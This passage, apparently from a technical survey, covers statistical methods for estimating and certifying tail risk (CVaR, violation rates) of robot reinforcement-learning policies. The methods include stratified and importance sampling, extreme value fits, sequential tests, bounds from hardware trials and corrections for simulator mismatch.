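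When both the training seed and the scene matter, the evaluator should resample both. To compare two policies in the same scenes, the evaluator should pair their results by scene in each resample, as *RoboRecover* does, so that a difficult scene affects both policies.

### Earlier measures of reliability

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed applying CVaR across training runs in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, as one of several measures based on CVaR. Across runs, they apply it to final performance. Within a run, they apply it to drops in performance from one evaluation to the next and to the fall from the highest performance so far. For a finished policy, they apply it to repeated rollouts.

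In the experiments on simulated control tasks, each algorithm had 30 training runs, and each final policy had 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their final policies were relatively unreliable. This was early evidence that algorithms can rank differently on typical and tail performance.

These measures keep variation between runs separate from variation between rollouts, so none of them is a pooled CVaR. Performance in a training run is already an average over episodes. If all of a method's policies behaved like policy C, every policy would have a CVaR of 100, but each run's mean cost would be about 10, and so would the CVaR across runs. Chan and colleagues also convert results to ranks before averaging over tasks, because reward scales differ between them. The ranks can show that one algorithm has a lighter tail than another, but not whether either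 meets a budget. Sample size is also a limit, because their Atari data have five runs per game, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR across runs is the worst run's result.

Researchers have continued to use these measures outside robotics. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the dispersion and CVaR scores into one ranking of algorithms for epidemic control, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) computes CVaR over rollouts of fixed policies.

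Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, addressed a different problem, how to compare typical performance from the 3 to 10 training runs that most papers use. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and found that the usual median score needed about 50 to 100 runs to have small uncertainty. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and outliers have little effect on it.

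This robustness is a defect when measuring tail risk. In the five-policy example, the interquartile mean of cost is 0 because the calculation discards the high-cost policy. A method could produce a disastrous policy in almost a quarter of its training runs without changing the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues did not intend it as a safety measure, and an evaluator can reasonably use it for return while reporting CVaR for cost. They also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, even for the more stable interquartile mean.

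Their other recommendation, the performance profile, is more useful here. It plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so the tail remains visible. Each run's score in their study is an average over 100 episodes, which hides bad episodes within a run, but the same plot works with individual episode costs. The curve's height at any cost limit is then the violation rate for that limit. With one curve per training seed, a reader can see whether the high-cost episodes come from one policy or from all of them.

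## Directed sampling and statistical models of the tail

In random rollouts of policy C, 99 out of 100 episodes had zero cost. An evaluator who knows which scenes are dangerous can run most of the rollouts in those scenes and correct for the oversampling afterward, which can reduce the number needed a hundredfold. An evaluator can also fit a curve to the largest observed costs and extrapolate. Both approaches rely on assumptions to reduce the number of rollouts, and if an assumption is wrong, the estimate can be precise but inaccurate.

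### Stratified sampling

Suppose that all of policy C's danger lies in the 2% of scenes that contain a staircase. Half of the episodes there cost 1,000, and episodes everywhere else cost nothing. The evaluator knows the 2% figure and knows that the other scenes are harmless, but doesn't know how often accidents happen near a staircase. If k of 100 rollouts in staircase scenes are costly, the estimated share of costly episodes overall is 0.02 × k/100. The CVaR estimate at α = 0.1 is then

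$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1}=\frac{1{,}000}{0.1}\times 0.02\times\frac{k}{100}=2k .$$

Since k averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate averages 100 with a standard error of 10. Random sampling needs 9,900 rollouts for the same precision. Even 5,000 random rollouts, which would include 100 staircase scenes on average, would be less precise, because the number of staircase scenes would also vary from sample to sample.

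Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each group of scenes is a stratum. Let P_h be the share of scenes in stratum h during deployment, n_h the number of rollouts the evaluator runs there, and s_h the standard deviation of max(C, q_α) within it. In a large sample,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_h\frac{P_h^2s_h^2}{n_h}.$$

For a fixed total number of rollouts, the variance of the stratified estimate is smallest when n_h is proportional to P_h s_h, a rule that Neyman published in 1934. Costs in the harmless scenes don't vary, so the rule assigns all 100 rollouts to the staircases.

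The same calculation shows what happens if the evaluator's knowledge is wrong.

| Actual situation | True CVaR | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Staircases in 4% of scenes | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5% of episodes elsewhere also cost 1,000 | 149 | 100 | 10 |

(α = 0.1, 100 rollouts in staircase scenes; author's own arithmetic.)

The rollouts look the same in all three cases, so the evaluator can't tell from them which case holds. The scene frequency usually has to be estimated from records of where the robot will work. If 10 of 500 recorded homes have a staircase, the estimate of 2% has a relative standard error of 31%, which adds an error of about 31 to the CVaR estimate, compared with 10 from the rollouts. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 4,900 records. These probably take less work to collect than rollouts, since counting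 staircases doesn't require running the policy.

Stratification lets an evaluator measure a known hazard with few rollouts, but it hardly reduces the number needed to rule out unknown ones. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, the evaluator needs 1,173 rollouts in the other scenes, all with zero cost, to show with 95% confidence that those scenes add at most 25 to the CVaR. That is almost as many as the 1,197 needed to certify a policy without knowing anything about its scenes.

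### Importance sampling

Strata work well when the danger depends on a few recognizable features. If it depends on a combination of friction, lighting and the timing of a push, the evaluator can instead draw conditions from a distribution that favors dangerous values. Let x stand for everything random in a rollout, p(x) for its probability in deployment and g(x) for its probability under the evaluator's chosen distribution, called the proposal. Each rollout gets the weight

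$$\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)}{g(x)},$$

so conditions that the proposal makes ten times too common count for a tenth as much. For any function f, the average of λ(x)f(x) under the proposal equals the average of f(x) in deployment, because g(x) cancels. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) uses this identity to estimate quantiles and CVaR during training. Putting the weights into the formula for CVaR as a minimum over trial thresholds w gives

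$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\min_w\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(x_i)\,(C_i-w)_+\Big\}.$$

The identity holds only if the proposal can sample every condition that matters. For failure probabilities, *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the proposal's range must contain the whole failure region. Sampling only staircase scenes violates this requirement if there is a hazard elsewhere.

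Suppose instead that each rollout of policy C is equally likely to take place in a staircase scene or another scene. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for staircases and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the rest. With 100 rollouts, the standard error rises from 10 to 17, or to 14 with exactly 50 rollouts of each kind. However, the estimate can now reflect a hidden hazard, since a single costly episode away from the staircases adds 196 to it. But if only 0.5% of episodes there are costly, a sample of about 50 will include none of them 78% of the time.

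*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) shows that the best proposal for estimating a failure probability is the deployment distribution restricted to failures. For CVaR, the best proposal weights the deployment distribution by how far each condition's cost exceeds the tail quantile. Every rollout would then contribute the same importance-weighted excess, so the estimate would have no noise. Building this proposal requires already knowing the quantity being estimated, so practical methods approximate the proposal.

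A poor approximation can be worse than random sampling, because a few rollouts with huge weights may dominate the estimate. If the evaluator alters the disturbance at every step, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps, so the risk grows with the length of the episode. If each ratio is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step and 1.04¹⁰⁰, about 50, after a hundred. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 rollouts of a hundred steps would then give an estimate about as precise as 20 unweighted ones.

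A defensive mixture draws a share ε of whole rollouts from the deployment distribution, so no importance weight can exceed 1/ε. Mixing separately at every step is weaker because it caps each step's ratio at 1/ε, but not the product of those ratios.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows where costs vary. Tail-Influence Sampling, the method that Bourigault and colleagues tested on CliffWalking, estimates where they vary from a first batch of samples. It requires a simulator that can start from any state. The evaluator picks a state and an action, observes the immediate reward and the next state, and combines many of these single steps into an estimated distribution of total return, where low returns are bad. The evaluator must decide how many samples to take from each state–action pair.

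The evaluator begins with a pilot that samples every pair equally often. A model fitted to the pilot gives a provisional tail quantile. For each pilot sample, the method then calculates how much that outcome would shift the CVaR estimate, adding up the effects over all the stages of an episode at which the robot might use the pair. The standard deviation of these shifts, σ_g for pair g, is the pair's influence score. If pair g receives n_g fresh samples, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

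$$\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

which is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. This is Neyman's rule again, with estimated scores instead of known ones. The method spreads a small share of the fresh samples evenly over all pairs, in case the pilot underrated some, and discards the pilot samples before computing the final estimate.

The scores can differ sharply even between pairs that look alike. Bourigault and colleagues give an example of two pairs that the robot visits equally often and whose rewards have the same mean and variance, but only one can lead to returns in the tail. When a fifth of the samples are split evenly between the two, the pair that can lead to the tail receives 90% of the total.

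On a slippery version of CliffWalking with 149 pairs and episodes of 20 steps, the method's mean squared error at α = 0.1 was 41% lower than when the evaluator allocated samples by how often the robot was estimated to visit each pair. It was 76% lower than with complete rollouts that used the same number of simulated steps (the fourfold difference mentioned earlier), which roughly halves the typical error. To match the accuracy of complete rollouts, the method needed between 32% and 45% as many steps. Targeting the tail explains only part of this gain, since the squared error was only 18% lower than when samples were allocated by their influence on the mean. Bourigault and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to pooling, because a sample from one pair informs every stage at which the robot might use it.

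In a controlled test with ten groups, the method's squared error was about a fifth of that from equal sampling when a single group produced the whole tail. When all ten mattered equally, it was four to five times higher, because the pilot used up samples and its noisy scores made the allocation worse. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also propose an anchored version, a defensive mixture that averages the influence-based shares with visit-based ones. Its error was about a third of that from equal sampling in the favorable case and 1.5 to 2 times as high in the unfavorable one.

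A pilot can also miss a rare disaster. If one state leads to disaster with probability 1%, 50 pilot samples from it will contain no disaster 61% of the time. The state's score may then be close to zero, and it will receive few further samples. The anchor helps only if the robot visits the state often.

Two other limits matter more for robots. The theory requires a finite list of states, but a walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and a camera-based policy receives millions of pixel values. The evaluator must also be able to sample each part of the process separately, which is rarely possible on hardware. When failures are rare, targeting the tail may not help at all. Bourigault and colleagues prove that the tail and mean scores are proportional when the share of imperfect episodes is below α. Policy C meets this condition at α = 0.1, where its CVaR is ten times the mean,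 so an allocation designed for the mean is also best for CVaR.

### Rare-event simulation

Researchers in automated driving have used importance sampling on a much larger scale, usually to estimate the probability of an accident. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a car with a learned driving policy among five other vehicles on a 2 km stretch of highway. They first trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic, which gave them the deployment distribution. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the rollout and estimated the probability that this time fell below a threshold.

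They built the proposal with the cross-entropy method. In each round, they drew a batch of rollouts, selected the most dangerous ones (the worst 1% in their main setting) and shifted the proposal toward the conditions that produced them, using weights to correct for sampling from the current proposal. Over repeated rounds, the proposal moved gradually toward accidents that the first batch was unlikely to contain. The final proposal made the other vehicles box in the test car and increased the speed of those behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

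The gain depended on how rare the event was. For a policy that used lidar instead of cameras, the rarest event had an estimated probability of 12.4 per million, based on a reference run of 1.3 million random rollouts. With 100,000 rollouts, the standard error was 8.9 per million for importance sampling and 14.1 per million for random sampling. For an event that occurred in about 0.19% of rollouts, the two standard errors were almost identical. A proposal aimed at one-in-a-million accidents may therefore be of little use for estimating CVaR at α = 0.1, unless those accidents account for most of the tail's cost.

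The comparison also leaves out the search for the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts. Random sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million for the rarest event, roughly half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling was more precise for a camera-based policy, even counting the search, for which O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 rollouts, followed by 50,000 final ones. Their standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with about 39 for 70,000 random rollouts.

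One of the lidar results also suggests some caution about reported standard errors. At an intermediate threshold, importance sampling gave 1,080 per million with a standard error of 95, while the reference value was 1,330 with a standard error of 32. The gap is 2.5 times their combined standard error. With four thresholds tested, it could be chance, but weighted estimates often come out too low when the sample lacks the few rollouts with large weights.

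Others have varied the approach. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of an accident from a given state as the expected reward in a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the accident, so that reinforcement learning methods can estimate it. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the gradient of the safety measure to move samples toward failure, and compares two learned approaches to autonomous navigation this way. Gradients may be harder to use for robot arms and legs, where a small change in position can determine whether contact happens.

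*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to legged robots and robot arms, mainly to collect training data. A small network trained on past rollouts scores how likely each candidate condition is to cause a failure. The candidates are 10,000 pieces of terrain for the Go2, a four-legged robot, and 1,331 pushes of varying direction and strength for a simulated arm. The proposal favors high scores but gives every candidate some chance. He, Tian and colleagues emphasize that the score ranks risks and is not a calibrated probability. In evaluation, a bad score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the weights use the recorded probability with which the proposal chose each condition.

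Directed sampling still relies on an assumed deployment distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues say that an accident probability is meaningful only if one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behavior, and they had a public traffic dataset to work from. An evaluator of household robots rarely has comparable data on how often a child runs past or a glass stands at the edge of a table.

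### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Falsification methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing is a well-known example. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes it as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely failures. A learned agent controls disturbances, such as pedestrian movements or sensor noise, and tries to make the policy under test fail. The preference for likely failures matters because almost any robot fails if the disturbances are extreme enough.

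A search of this kind helps an engineer find failures to fix, but it doesn't give a violation rate. If 400 of 1,000 searched rollouts end in a collision, the rate in deployment could be 10% or one in a billion, because the search selected the conditions. The probability of the most likely failure can't replace the violation rate either, since that rate is the total probability of all failures and there may be millions of less likely ones. A search that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failure space.

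Finding failures and estimating how often they occur can use mostly the same methods. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses the same adversarial setup as stress testing, but treats the adversary as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Because the adversary chooses disturbances at random with known probabilities, the evaluator can compute a weight for every rollout and estimate the frequency of failure. This would not work with an adversary that always chose the most damaging disturbance, because it would never reach the other failures.

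*ROBOGATE* tests robots that pick up and place objects. It uses one round of sampling to locate the boundary between success and failure and a second round near that boundary, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the risk of failure from the conditions. The share of failures near the boundary is a poor estimate of the failure rate in deployment, but an evaluator could average the predicted risk over the conditions the robot will meet there. That average would be only as accurate as the regression, which may be least accurate far from the boundary, where the robot spends most of its time.

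### Fitting a model to the largest costs

When α is so small that the sample has few tail episodes or none, an evaluator can choose a lower threshold u, fit a curve to the costs above it and extrapolate. This is the peaks-over-threshold method from extreme value theory. It relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which shows that for a wide class of distributions the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

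$$\Pr[C-u>y\mid C>u]\approx\Big(1+\frac{\kappa y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\kappa}.$$

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape κ sets how quickly large excesses become rarer. At κ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). A positive κ gives a heavy tail, and a negative κ caps costs at u − β/κ. The evaluator usually estimates both parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

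Let ζ be the share of episodes that cost more than u. The probability of a cost above z is then ζ times the expression above with y = z − u. Setting this equal to α and solving for z gives the tail quantile, and adding the average excess beyond that point gives CVaR:

$$q_\alpha=u+\frac{\beta}{\kappa}\Big[\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\Big)^{\kappa}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=q_\alpha+\frac{\beta+\kappa(q_\alpha-u)}{1-\kappa}.$$

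The formulas hold when α ≤ ζ and κ < 1. When κ ≥ 1, the average excess is infinite, and so is CVaR.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rollouts have costs above 50, and that the fit gives β = 20 and κ = 0.3. At α = 0.01, the tail quantile is 116 and the CVaR is 173. But with 100 excesses, the estimate of κ has a standard error of about 0.13, so any value from 0.05 to 0.55 is plausible. Across that range, the CVaR goes from 122 to 300 if β is held at 20. In a real fit, β tends to fall when κ rises, which narrows the CVaR range somewhat. At α = 0.1, the model would add little because the sample already contains 100 tail episodes to average.

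If the threshold u is too low, the fit is biased because the excesses include ordinary episodes that the theorem does not cover, but if u is too high, few excesses remain and the estimate of κ is very noisy. A common check is to plot the average excess against the threshold. Above a suitable u, the plot should follow a straight line with slope κ/(1 − κ), and the estimate of κ should stay roughly constant as u rises. Reading these plots takes judgment, so an evaluator should report the result for several thresholds instead of choosing one after seeing the results.

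Episode costs in robotics often don't suit the generalized Pareto model. In a task with a ceiling of 1,000, many bad episodes may cost exactly 1,000, but the model assigns zero probability to any single value. For policy C, every excess is identical, so the likelihood has no maximum. Costs that take only a few whole-number values cause similar problems, although counts spread over hundreds of values can be close enough to continuous. The method is better suited to continuous measurements, such as peak contact force or the smallest distance to a person, if the software records them without a cap.

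An even stronger assumption is that severe accidents are extreme versions of moderate ones. Suppose a robot's routine bumps have exponentially distributed costs with mean 10, as for policy D, but in 0.2% of episodes it falls down a staircase at a cost of 1,000. The robot has a 37% chance of never falling in 500 rollouts. If it never falls, a perfect fit to the bumps gives a CVaR of 56 at α = 0.01, while the true value is 247. No diagnostic plot would reveal the error, because data on bumps contain no information about falls.

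Researchers have also used extreme value theory in training. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML in 2025, models the highest costs seen in training and constrains an extreme quantile of the policy's cost instead of the mean. The algorithm also replays extreme episodes more often so that it learns more from them. It violated its limits less often than methods that constrain the mean, and had less variance than methods that estimate the quantile by regression. These results don't show how severe the remaining violations were.

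### Comparing policies

An engineer choosing between policies needs to know which has the lowest CVaR, and the policy with the lowest mean cost may not be the one. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2021) gives an example with three options, shown here with 0.5 added to every cost to avoid negative numbers.

| | Cost in 80% of cases | Cost in 20% of cases | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
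|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Option 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The option with the lowest mean has the highest CVaR.

Agrawal and colleagues study procedures that decide after each sample which option to try next and stop when they can identify the best one with a probability of error of at most δ. They prove that if costs may have any distribution, no such procedure can find the option with the lowest CVaR in a finite expected number of samples. Bounds on CVaR are impossible without a limit on the tail for the same reason. A cost ceiling is sufficient to make the search possible, and so is a weaker limit on the average of a power of the cost. Finding the option with the lowest tail quantile requires no such limit.

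For CVaR under such a limit, no valid procedure needs fewer samples than theirs as δ approaches zero. This result doesn't establish how many rollouts a comparison at δ = 0.05 would take. They also derive confidence intervals for CVaR that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them, so sequential testing of tails is possible in principle.

The sequential tests that roboticists use mostly compare means. N-SCORE, the test from Snyder and colleagues, needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, but it also compares mean scores. It can compare violation rates, since these are averages of zeros and ones. It can also compare CVaRs when each policy has nonzero cost in less than a share α of episodes, as policies B and C do at α = 0.1. In general, though, policies can rank differently by mean than by CVaR.

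A sequential test for means can still certify a single policy's tail. For any trial threshold w that the evaluator fixes beforehand,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le w+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-w)_+]}{\alpha},$$

and the expectation on the right is an ordinary mean of a quantity between 0 and U − w, where U is the cost ceiling. If a valid sequential bound shows that the right-hand side is at most d, the policy is tail-safe. A badly chosen w makes the test harder to pass but never invalid.

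Directed sampling further complicates comparisons between policies, because each policy may need its own proposal. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, explain that using importance sampling to find the decision with the lowest CVaR requires a suitable proposal for every decision. Conditions that defeat one robot policy may be easy for another, so a proposal tuned to the first would rarely sample the second's failures, yet the estimate for the second would look precise.

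The earlier correction for choosing the policy with the lowest bound allows for the worst case, in which all m candidates have the same true value. Vincent and colleagues show that if the candidates' costs fall in ranges that don't overlap, the same policy always wins and its bound keeps its full confidence of 1 − δ. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies, so the correction is still needed.

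The correction also assumes that each policy has independent rollouts. Evaluators often test all candidates in the same randomly drawn scenes to make comparisons fairer, which makes the bounds dependent. Vincent and colleagues say that evaluators must then use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, which allows each policy an error probability of δ/m. The practical difference is almost zero: for 20 candidates at δ = 0.05, the allowed probability is 0.0025 instead of 0.00256.

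Correcting for multiple candidates at all takes many more rollouts. With one candidate and a cost ceiling of 1,000, certifying a CVaR of at most 25 takes 1,197 rollouts, all with an episode cost of zero. With 20 candidates in shared scenes, it takes 2,394 for each candidate, or 47,880 in total. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a policy from a small first test and then running 1,197 fresh rollouts of that policy alone. If that policy fails and the evaluator tries to certify the runner-up, the permitted error has to cover both attempts.

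## Trials on physical robots and under changed conditions

A simulator can run 1,197 rollouts of one policy overnight, but few hardware evaluations include even a tenth as many. Such small samples limit what hardware evaluations can show about the tail of episode cost. A large simulated sample can replace them only if the simulator reproduces the robot's rare accidents.

### How many trials evaluations run

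*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 report tests on a physical robot, and 19 of the 89 do not state how many trials were run. Among the 39 papers that give a number of trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Another 24 give only a total, ranging from 12 to 750 trials.

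Some evaluations use more rollouts. According to Abuelsamen, a Toyota Research Institute team runs 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, with the policies in random order and the evaluators unaware of which one is running. The team chose these numbers by convention, not from a target precision. ArmnetBench compares seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks with low-cost robot arms. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) reports 3,118 rollouts in total, with a target of 30 per task and policy and an actual range of 29 to 60. The larger counts can be misleading because the repeat sessions for one policy, MolmoAct 2, used an earlier checkpoint. The two checkpoints are different policies, so a bound for either can use only the rollouts from that checkpoint.

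The table gives the 95% confidence bounds for these sample sizes if the trials are independent and all have zero cost. The cost ceiling is 1,000.

| Trials | Violation rate at most | Ranked cost that bounds the quantile, α = 0.1 | CVaR bound (DKW), α = 0.1 | CVaR bound from the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | largest | 1,000 | 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | second-largest | 1,000 | 582 |
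| 200 | 1.5% | 13th-largest | 865 | 149 |

(Author's own arithmetic.)

Fifty trials are enough for a useful bound on the tail quantile, but a policy that violates the limit in 5% of episodes has only a 28% chance of being shown to violate it in at most 10%. The distribution-free CVaR bound is uninformative at this sample size, and the violation-rate method gives a bound of 582, which is 23 times the budget of 25. Fifty trials without a violation would prove tail safety only if no episode could cost more than about 43.

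Most hardware evaluations don't record a cost. In ArmnetBench, an operator labeled each rollout successful, suboptimal or failed, and 73% failed. A failed rollout might have ended with a dropped cube or with the arm hitting the table, and the label doesn't distinguish them. Someone could use the three camera views and joint positions in the released data to score collisions afterward, but not contact forces. A cost that adds up over time would also be hard to interpret, because Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful rollouts at completion but let failures run until the operator chose to stop them.

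The independence assumption is also doubtful for trials on physical robots. Some ArmnetBench objects wore down during the tests, and two camera problems affected every policy except MolmoAct 2. Nobody recorded where the objects started, so readers cannot check whether particular layouts caused the failures.

Abuelsamen proposes a stricter protocol that uses about 100 real trials to measure one success rate to within ten percentage points. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each. The protocol measures success, robustness, performance on unseen objects and several other quantities, but not tail cost on hardware.

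### Bounds for behavior-cloning policies

Behavior cloning trains a policy to imitate human demonstrations, often recorded on the robot itself. Training this way doesn't require a simulator, so there may be none to evaluate the policy in. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds for this situation that cover the whole distribution of performance.

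They measure reward, so the dangerous tail is at the low end. Suppose that for every value x, policy 1 has a reward of x or less no more often than policy 2 does. Policy 1 is then preferable by any measure that favors higher rewards. (If the two curves cross, neither policy is preferable in this sense.) The worst-case bound is the least preferable distribution consistent with the data:

$$\overline F(x)=F_n(x)+\varepsilon ,$$

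where F_n(x) is the observed share of rollouts with a reward of at most x. With the chosen confidence, the true share is no higher than F̄(x) at every x simultaneously. An evaluator can therefore read off bounds on the mean, any quantile and CVaR from the same curve.

The earlier CVaR bound uses the same construction with a slightly larger ε. It approximates this margin with the DKW inequality, while Vincent and colleagues compute it exactly from a formula published in 1951. For 50 rollouts at 95% confidence, the exact calculation lowers ε from 0.173 to 0.170. At α = 0.1, the CVaR bound becomes informative at about 147 rollouts instead of 150.

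The evaluator specifies a confidence level and a tightness, and the method computes the smallest number of rollouts that achieves both. For a continuous score, the tightness is the margin ε. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires about 150 rollouts, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 600.

When outcomes are success or failure, the measure of tightness is the "maximum expected shortage". The shortage is how far the lower bound falls short of the true success rate. For each possible true success rate, the evaluator averages the shortage over all possible samples, then takes the largest of these averages. At 50 rollouts and 95% confidence, the maximum expected shortage is 0.118, so the bound is on average at most about 12 percentage points too low.

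Their bound on the success rate is tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which removes the slack caused by whole-number counts. But two evaluators with identical results can publish different bounds. After four successes in 50 trials, the 95% lower bound can fall anywhere from 2.8% to 4.0%, depending on the random number.

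The hardware experiment tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. Vincent and colleagues ran 50 trials with a second red object in view and 50 with only non-red objects added. The policy succeeded in 4 trials with the second red object, giving a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate, and in 38 trials with the non-red objects, giving a lower bound of 64.1%. By these bounds, the policy would meet a 60% success requirement only in the second setting.

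These results help decide where a policy works, but they don't show how severe its failures are. The researchers tested the whole-distribution bound only in simulation, on five manipulation tasks with altered colors. For each task they computed 100 bounds from 40 rollouts each, and between 91% and 97% of the bounds held, close to the intended 95%. The new colors greatly reduced performance on two tasks and made little difference on the other three, which shows how hard it is to guess which changes matter.

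Like the earlier CVaR bound, this bound is weakest in the tail. After 50 perfect trials, it allows up to 17% of episodes to have the worst possible reward, while the binomial bound allows up to 5.8%.

### When simulation and reality differ

In their 2023 paper on simulation rollouts, Vincent and colleagues analyze how far the real cost distribution can depart from the simulated one before a bound fails. They measure the harmful difference by

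$$\eta=\sup_x\big[F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{real}}(x)\big].$$

In other words, for any limit, the real violation rate is at most η higher than the simulated one. (They write α for this quantity, which here is the tail fraction.)

Suppose that a policy costs exactly 10 in every simulated episode. On hardware, 1% of episodes cost 1,000 instead, so η is 0.01.

| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
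| Mean | 10 | 19.9 |
| Tail quantile, α = 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 109 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |

The mean rises by about 10 and stays within the budget of 25. CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by 99, to more than four times the budget. The tail quantile doesn't change, because fewer than a tenth of the episodes are affected.

If episode cost is capped at U, a shift of η can raise the mean by at most ηU and CVaR by at most ηU/α. CVaR is therefore up to ten times as sensitive as the mean to the same simulator error at α = 0.1, and up to a hundred times as sensitive at α = 0.01.

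The 2023 paper shows how to widen each bound so that it keeps its confidence when the shift is at most η:

- For the violation rate, add η to the bound.
- For the tail quantile at α, use the bound for the smaller tail fraction α − η.
- For the mean and CVaR, replace the DKW margin ε with ε + η.

For the tail quantile at α = 0.1, a shift of η = 0.05 raises the minimum sample from 29 rollouts to 59. If η is 0.1 or more, no number of simulated rollouts gives a bound. CVaR is harder to certify because, with a ceiling of 1,000 and a budget of 25, the violation rate plus η must be at most 0.0025. So if the simulator could be off by 0.25 percentage points, no number of rollouts can prove tail safety in this way. The corresponding limit for showing that the mean is within budget is 2.5 percentage points.

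Without this correction, a larger simulated sample makes the bound more sensitive to simulator error, because the bound lies closer to the simulated quantile. With 29 rollouts, the largest cost fails to bound the quantile at α = 0.1 at most 4.7% of the time, and a shift of one percentage point raises this limit to 6.5%. With 1,000 rollouts, the bound is the 85th-largest cost, and the same shift can raise the error probability from 5% to about 27%. For the CVaR bound with 1,000 rollouts, the shift raises the guaranteed limit on the error probability from 5% to 19%.

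Vincent and colleagues checked the analysis by varying the spread of starting states for two simulated robots. For the first robot, they left the quantile bound uncorrected, and it held at least as often as the theory predicted. When the actual spread was smaller than the assumed one, the bound held more often than intended, even though η was above zero. For the second robot, they widened the failure-rate bounds to allow for shifts of up to 15 percentage points, and the bounds held at the stated confidence level whenever the actual shift was within that allowance. These tests support the mathematics, but because they compared one simulation with another, they do not show how large η is for a real robot.

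Measuring η is the main difficulty, and for rare accidents it may require as many hardware trials as certifying the policy directly. If the simulated policy never incurs any cost, then η is exactly the share of real episodes that do. Proving that this share is at most 0.0025 takes 1,197 cost-free hardware trials, which would certify the policy without any simulation. A simulator can save trials only if there is other evidence, such as measurements of friction or sensor error, that it reproduces accidents correctly.

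### CORE-RL and deliberate noise

Another approach is to add noise to the simulation and check how much the policy tolerates. In *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues propose this as an acceptance test for vendor-supplied policies whose inner workings are hidden. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so a policy cannot pass by ending episodes early or standing still.

Under one set of conditions, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures or 132 with three. A guarantee that covers nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise at once requires a stricter error limit for each combination. This raises the minimum from 45 to 88 failure-free episodes per combination, or 792 in total.

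The experiments tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each policy was trained with one seed and run for 10,000 episodes per set of conditions. Without noise, two policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The results for the one trained on PointGoal1 show how different kinds of noise affect it. Noise levels are given as fractions of the full range of each sensor or actuator.

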